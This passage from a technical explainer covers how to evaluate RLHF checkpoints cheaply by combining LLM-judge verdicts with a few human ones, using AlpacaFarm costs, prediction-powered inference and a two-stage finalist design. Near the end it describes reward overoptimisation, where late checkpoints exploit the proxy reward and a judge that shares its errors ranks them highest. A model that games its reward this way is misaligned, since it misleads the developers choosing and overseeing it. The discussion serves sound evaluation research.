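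These prices are out of date, so a developer should use current quotes. The price of a human verdict is roughly the hourly wage multiplied by the time the verdict takes. The students who checked programs for Wen and colleagues spent 558 seconds on each program written by the model after RLHF. At AlpacaFarm's wage, that would cost $3.26, about 11 times as much as one of AlpacaFarm's human comparisons. The price of a simulated verdict depends on how much text the judge reads and writes, so long conversations and written reasoning raise it, and showing each pair in both orders doubles it.

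### What a cheap verdict is worth

A 25-fold difference in price does not imply a 25-fold difference in information, because random errors in a judge's verdicts shrink the measured lead of one model over another. How much they shrink it depends on whose verdicts count as correct.

Suppose first that the target is the verdict of a randomly chosen rater. Each human verdict is then correct by definition, and if a judge agrees with 65% of them, a true win-rate of 55% appears as 51.5% in its verdicts. Detecting that lead takes about 8,700 simulated verdicts or 784 human ones. At 2023 prices, the simulated verdicts cost $105 and the human ones $235, so the judge is still cheaper, but only by a factor of 2.25.

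If the target is the verdict that most raters would give, a developer needs only about 14% more simulated verdicts than human ones, because individual raters in AlpacaFarm disagreed with that verdict almost as often as the simulated annotators did. Simulation is then about 22 times cheaper. This second calculation suits AlpacaFarm better, because the first counts the raters' own inconsistency as error by the simulated annotators.

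Neither calculation allows for bias, which more verdicts can't remove. If a judge's win-rate for a checkpoint is 3 points too high, it stays 3 points too high however many verdicts are collected. A sample of 278 human comparisons has the same typical error and would have cost $83 at 2023 prices. With a bias of 1 point, unlimited simulated verdicts are as accurate as 2,500 human comparisons, which would have cost $750. In a choice between checkpoints, only the difference between the judge's biases for them matters.

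A high rate of agreement with people does little to limit this bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with people at rate r can overrate or underrate a model by up to 1 − r. In the worst case, it overrates one model and underrates another by that amount, so its ranking is certain to be right only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). With 90% agreement, the gap must exceed 20 points. Separating two models 2 points apart would require 99% agreement with people on each of them.

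Real judges rarely come close to the worst case, but Dorner and colleagues describe one realistic way for a ranking to go badly wrong. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and every candidate answers correctly whenever the judge does. The candidates then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where a better candidate disagrees with the judge more often, so the judge ranks the candidates in reverse order. When the researchers used Llama 3 70B this way to score the ten leading models on a knowledge test, the ranking was badly scrambled, although 79% of the judge's answers were correct.

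### Correcting the judge with a few human verdicts

A developer can measure a judge's bias on a small sample and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning system. Applied to a win-rate, it gives

corrected win-rate = judge's average on N prompts + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on n other prompts

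Suppose the judge prefers a checkpoint's response on 58% of 5,000 prompts. On another 400 prompts, people prefer the checkpoint's response 52% of the time and the judge prefers it 57% of the time. The judge overestimated the human win-rate by 5 points, so subtracting 5 points from 58% gives a corrected win-rate of 53%. On average, this estimate equals the true human win-rate, however inaccurate the judge is.

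A poor judge can still make the estimate noisier. When win-rates are near 50%, a human verdict has a variance of 0.25. The difference between the human and simulated verdicts has a variance about equal to the share of prompts on which they disagree, which is 0.35 at 65% agreement. The developer would therefore have done better to ignore the judge and average the 400 human verdicts. The simple correction helps only if agreement exceeds 75%.

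*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the predictions. The estimate becomes

human average on n prompts + λ × (judge's average on N prompts − judge's average on the same n prompts)

A weight λ of 1 gives the original method, and 0 leaves the human average alone. With λ at 0.6, the example gives 52% + 0.6 × 1% = 52.6%. When N is large and both sets of verdicts are near 50%, the best weight equals ρ, the correlation between human and simulated verdicts on the same prompt. (Here ρ measures agreement between verdicts, not the shared errors of two scorers.) With the best weight, each human verdict is worth at most

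1 / (1 − ρ²)

verdicts used alone. If the judge agrees with people on a share a of prompts, ρ is about 2a − 1, so a judge with 65% agreement has a ρ of 0.3 and makes each human verdict worth at most 1.10.

The gains in practice have been modest. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) took about 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models, hid most of the votes, and estimated the models' Bradley-Terry scores from the rest plus GPT-4o mini's verdicts. The correction improved the estimates as much as adding 20 to 25% more human votes would have. With other judges the gain ranged from 20 to 35%, which corresponds to a ρ between about 0.4 and 0.5. The correction also brought the estimated ranking closer to the ranking based on all the votes.

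Disagreement among raters limits the gain from even an ideal judge. In AlpacaFarm, a single rater picked the response most people would prefer about 74% of the time, so a judge that always picked that response would agree with single verdicts only that often. Each human verdict would then be worth at most 1.30 verdicts used without the judge. For InstructGPT's more consistent contractors, the rate was about 84%, which would raise the limit to 1.86. Training raters better therefore makes each verdict more accurate and also lets a good judge add more.

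Two conditions have to hold for the correction to work. Boyeau and colleagues stress that the labelled prompts must represent the whole set. If people rate only short prompts because those are quicker, the correction removes the judge's bias on short prompts and leaves its bias on long ones. (They also derive a version that reweights the labelled prompts when the developer knows how the two sets differ.)

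Second, the predictions must not depend on the data used for the correction, a condition that *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasises. A developer who revises the judge's instructions until the judge agrees with the 400 human verdicts, or trains a reward model on those verdicts, will find little bias on those 400, and the correction will be too small for the other 5,000.

### Why each candidate needs its own correction

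With 20 candidates, it is tempting to measure the judge's errors once and apply the same correction to all of them. One way to do this starts from two rates: t, how often the judge picks a policy's response when people prefer it, and f, how often it picks that response when people prefer the reference's. If the true win-rate is w, the judge reports wt + (1 − w)f, so

w = (reported win-rate − f) / (t − f)

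*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds an estimate from these two rates and lets them differ between kinds of output. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a correction that reduced bias on Chatbot Arena data. It reports that this approach can have lower variance than human ratings alone if the judge is accurate enough, and that choosing how to divide the human labels among types of response narrows the confidence interval.

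Because t and f describe how the judge behaves given the human preference, they can stay the same when the win-rate changes. The developer can therefore reuse them for another checkpoint if the judge makes the same kinds of error on it, but RLHF may change those errors.

Suppose that for an early checkpoint t is 70%, f is 30% and the true win-rate is 52%. The judge's figure is 50.8%, which the formula correctly converts to 52%. A later checkpoint has learned a style that the judge overrates, raising t to 75% and f to 40%. Its true win-rate is 50%, but the judge's figure is 57.5%. With the early checkpoint's rates, the formula turns this into 69%. The shared correction makes the developer's mistake worse because it enlarges the lead created by the judge's new bias, as if it were a real lead that random errors had shrunk.

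*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies differences of this kind between models as the main risk of a shared correction. A separate correction for each model avoids that risk, but it can still fail if the responses people labelled differ from those the model gives in the test. Small sets of labels also make the corrected estimates unstable, because the formula magnifies errors. With t at 65% and f at 35%, it divides by 0.3, so any error in the reported win-rate more than triples.

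### How many simulated verdicts to buy for each human one

Since each candidate needs its own human verdicts, the remaining question is how to divide the money. Suppose people rate n prompts and the judge rates M, including those n. With the best weight, the variance of the corrected win-rate is

Var(human verdict) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/M]

The first term is the part of human opinion that the judge can't predict, and only more human verdicts reduce it. The second term is the part that the judge can predict, and more simulated verdicts reduce it. If a human verdict costs c_h and a simulated one c_s, the total cost is c_h × n + c_s × M. For a fixed total, the variance is lowest when an extra dollar reduces both terms equally:

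(1 − ρ²) / (c_h × n²) = ρ² / (c_s × M²)

Solving for M/n gives the number of simulated verdicts to buy for each human one:

M/n = √[(c_h/c_s) × ρ²/(1 − ρ²)]

This is 3.75 at a price ratio of 25 to 1 and a ρ of 0.6. The table compares the cheapest mixture with human verdicts alone at the same precision. The last column shows the result if simulated verdicts became 40 times cheaper relative to human ones.

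| Correlation ρ | Agreement when win-rates are near 50% | Most that one human verdict can be worth | Simulated verdicts per human verdict, at 25 to 1 | Cost relative to human verdicts alone, at 25 to 1 | Cost relative to human verdicts alone, at 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 1.10 | 1.6 | 103% | 93% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 1.56 | 3.75 | 85% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 2.78 | 6.7 | 58% | 39% |

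At the 2023 prices, a mixture of human verdicts and those of a judge with 65% agreement cost slightly more than human verdicts alone. The mixture broke even at a ρ of about 0.38, or 69% agreement. Using the judges that Boyeau and colleagues tested would have saved between 1 and 7%.

Even a free judge can reduce the total cost by at most a share ρ², which is 9% when ρ is 0.3 and 36% when it is 0.6. Once simulated verdicts cost almost nothing, a developer gains more from a judge that agrees with people more often than from a cheaper one.

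*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar rule for the share of prompts that the more expensive rater should label. The two rules agree when the judge is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often people agree with it. At a ρ of 0.6 and a price ratio of 25 to 1, people should label about 27% of the prompts. If the judge's errors are too large compared with the variation in human verdicts, people should label every prompt.

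### The limit of two

Dorner and colleagues bounded the gain from any such correction when the model under test is better than its judge. They consider tests in which each response is either right or wrong, or either wins or loses. Let b be the share of responses that deserve a positive verdict, and a the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct. If 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the correction can at most double the effective number of human labels.

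If a share b of the responses are correct, a judge that approves every response is right at rate b. A judge with an agreement rate below b makes more mistakes than that, so it can't be tracking the truth very closely, even if its agreement rate is high. For example, if a model answers 95% of questions correctly, a judge that is right about 94% of its answers can at most double the value of the human labels.

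The limit of two often doesn't apply when choosing between checkpoints by win-rate. If a checkpoint wins 50% of its comparisons (b) and the judge agrees with people on 65% of them (a), a is greater than b and the theorem sets no limit. The general bound of 1/(1 − ρ²) still holds, however. Near a win-rate of 50%, the gain exceeds two only if the judge agrees with individual human verdicts more than about 85% of the time, which is more often than InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other. The limit of two is more relevant to tests of accuracy or safety, where a good model passes most items.

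Dorner and colleagues then calculated the largest possible gains on real data. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of structured tasks for chat models, they treated experts' preferences as the truth and GPT-4 as the judge. The possible gain approached a factor of two for some of the six models but never reached it. On the knowledge test MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting judges give probabilities instead of firm verdicts consistently raised the gains, but only one more model exceeded two, and only slightly.

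A developer can get past the limit when judging is much easier than doing the task, and tests that a program can score are an extreme case. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model it is testing, the limit rises from two to four. The theorem also assumes that people label a simple random sample, so a developer who chooses which prompts to label may do better.

### Choosing which prompts people label

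Human verdicts are more useful on prompts where the judge is unreliable than on prompts where it is almost certainly right. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues show how to use this without introducing bias. The chance that a person labels a prompt is proportional to the judge's expected error on it, measured as the square root of the average squared error. Above a certain expected error, a person always labels the prompt. The correction then weights each human label by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a label on a prompt with a 20% chance counts five times.

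In their main test, the method needed only about 40% of the usual budget to estimate GPT-4's win-rate against Claude 2.1 with a typical error of 5 points. This test was easier than checkpoint selection in three ways. First, both raters were language models. The majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash stood in for the expensive rater, and a small Gemma model trained to predict those verdicts was the cheap one. Second, the researchers took the method's settings from votes on other models. Third, an error of 5 points, which 100 independent verdicts would also give, is too coarse for most choices between checkpoints, although the savings grew as the target error shrank.

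When the researchers instead used the first 200 labels to estimate the settings, the gains were smaller but consistent. On a question-answering dataset with real human labels, choosing prompts by the judge's uncertainty was only slightly better than choosing them at random. A version given the judge's true errors often did much better, so the weak point was the judge's estimate of its own uncertainty. The simpler method, labelling a fixed share at random, improved on expensive ratings alone in all their experiments.

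Lee reached a related conclusion about human verdicts without a judge. If one policy's lead is spread over many kinds of prompt, as it was in most of the comparisons in Lee's data, no way of distributing the verdicts across prompts does much better than following their natural mix. If a few kinds of prompt account for most of the lead, a small first round of verdicts can identify them and a second round can concentrate on them.

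Lee also recommends switching to curated prompts when the required sample is too large, arguing that they produce larger leads. The evidence for this is mixed. For pairs of models that people rated on both MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, win-rates varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench. But the median lead was smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 points) than on Chatbot Arena (32.1 points), though these medians come from different sets of pairs. The policy that wins on curated prompts also may not be the one that would win on users' own prompts.

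### Twenty checkpoints and three finalists

All these methods make the estimate for a single candidate more precise. A developer with many candidates can save more money by having people rate only the promising ones. Suppose a training run produces 20 checkpoints, and the developer pays AlpacaFarm's 2023 prices. Simulated annotators first score every checkpoint on 805 prompts, which costs $193. People then compare each of the top three with a reference model on 784 prompts, which costs $706. The total is $899, whereas human ratings of all 20 on 805 prompts would cost $4,830.

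The cheaper design does not necessarily lead to a worse choice. Suppose the true win-rates of the 20 checkpoints have a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose also that the errors in their simulated scores, including bias, have the same standard deviation and are unrelated to quality. On average, the best checkpoint's true win-rate is 3.7 points above the mean.

| Design | Cost | Average quality of the chosen checkpoint, in points above the mean |
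|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | $193 | 2.6 |
| People rate all 20 | $4,830 | 2.8 |
| Simulation, then people rate three finalists | $899 | 2.9 |

The two-stage design does slightly better than people alone because each finalist has to do well on two separate measurements. Under these assumptions, the human stage adds only 0.3 points to what simulation achieves for $193, but it matters much more when the assumptions fail.

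The most dangerous failure occurs when the judge shares the errors of the training reward, because the top three checkpoints may then all be overoptimised. In the earlier example of overoptimisation, gold reward peaked at a distance of about 7.4 from the starting policy. If 20 checkpoints lie at distances from 1 to 20, a judge that follows the proxy chooses the three most distant as finalists. The best of these has a gold reward of 0.39, so even raters who made no mistakes would have no good checkpoint to choose.

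One of the three places should therefore go to an earlier checkpoint that the developer chooses without the judge, for example by using a benchmark with fixed answers or by picking a point in the run in advance. In the example, the checkpoint at distance 5 has a gold reward of 1.39. AlpacaFarm's PPO runs peaked early, so the developer should probably look well before the end of training. The earlier checkpoint takes the place of the judge's third choice, which is usually a small loss. If people prefer it to the two that the judge ranked higher, the developer also learns that the judge has been rewarding the wrong things and can send more early checkpoints to the raters.

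For the same $706, the developer can detect smaller differences between the finalists by having people compare them directly. With 784 comparisons against a reference for each finalist, the difference between two finalists has a standard error of about 2.5 points if the verdicts are independent, so the test has 80% power only for a gap of about 7 points. With 784 direct comparisons for each of the three pairs, the test can detect a 55% win rate between any two finalists. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, each pair's result also helps estimate the others, and the detectable lead falls to about 4 points. The developer still needs comparisons with a reference to learn whether any finalist is better than the current model. For that, the current model can take one of the three places or be added as a fourth model.

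Prediction-powered inference could reduce the cost of the human stage a little. With a ρ of 0.6, about 577 human verdicts and 2,164 simulated ones are as precise as 784 human verdicts alone. For three finalists, the cost falls from $706 to $597. The developer must find the extra prompts, and each finalist's correction must come from human verdicts on its own responses.

The human stage should use prompts that weren't used in the simulated stage. The finalists reached the top three partly because the first 805 prompts happened to suit them, and human ratings on the same prompts would still favor them somewhat for that reason. Prediction-powered inference doesn't remove this bias if the judge's large average comes from the first stage, because the correction measures only how far the judge differs from people, and prompts that suit a model can raise its ratings from both.

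Choosing among the finalists introduces luck again. If all three were equally good, their highest human win-rate against the reference would be about 1.5 points too high on average because of the winner's curse. A developer who wants to publish an accurate figure therefore needs 784 more human comparisons on fresh prompts, for the winner alone. These cost $235 and bring the total to $1,134, less than a quarter of the cost of having people rate all 20 models.
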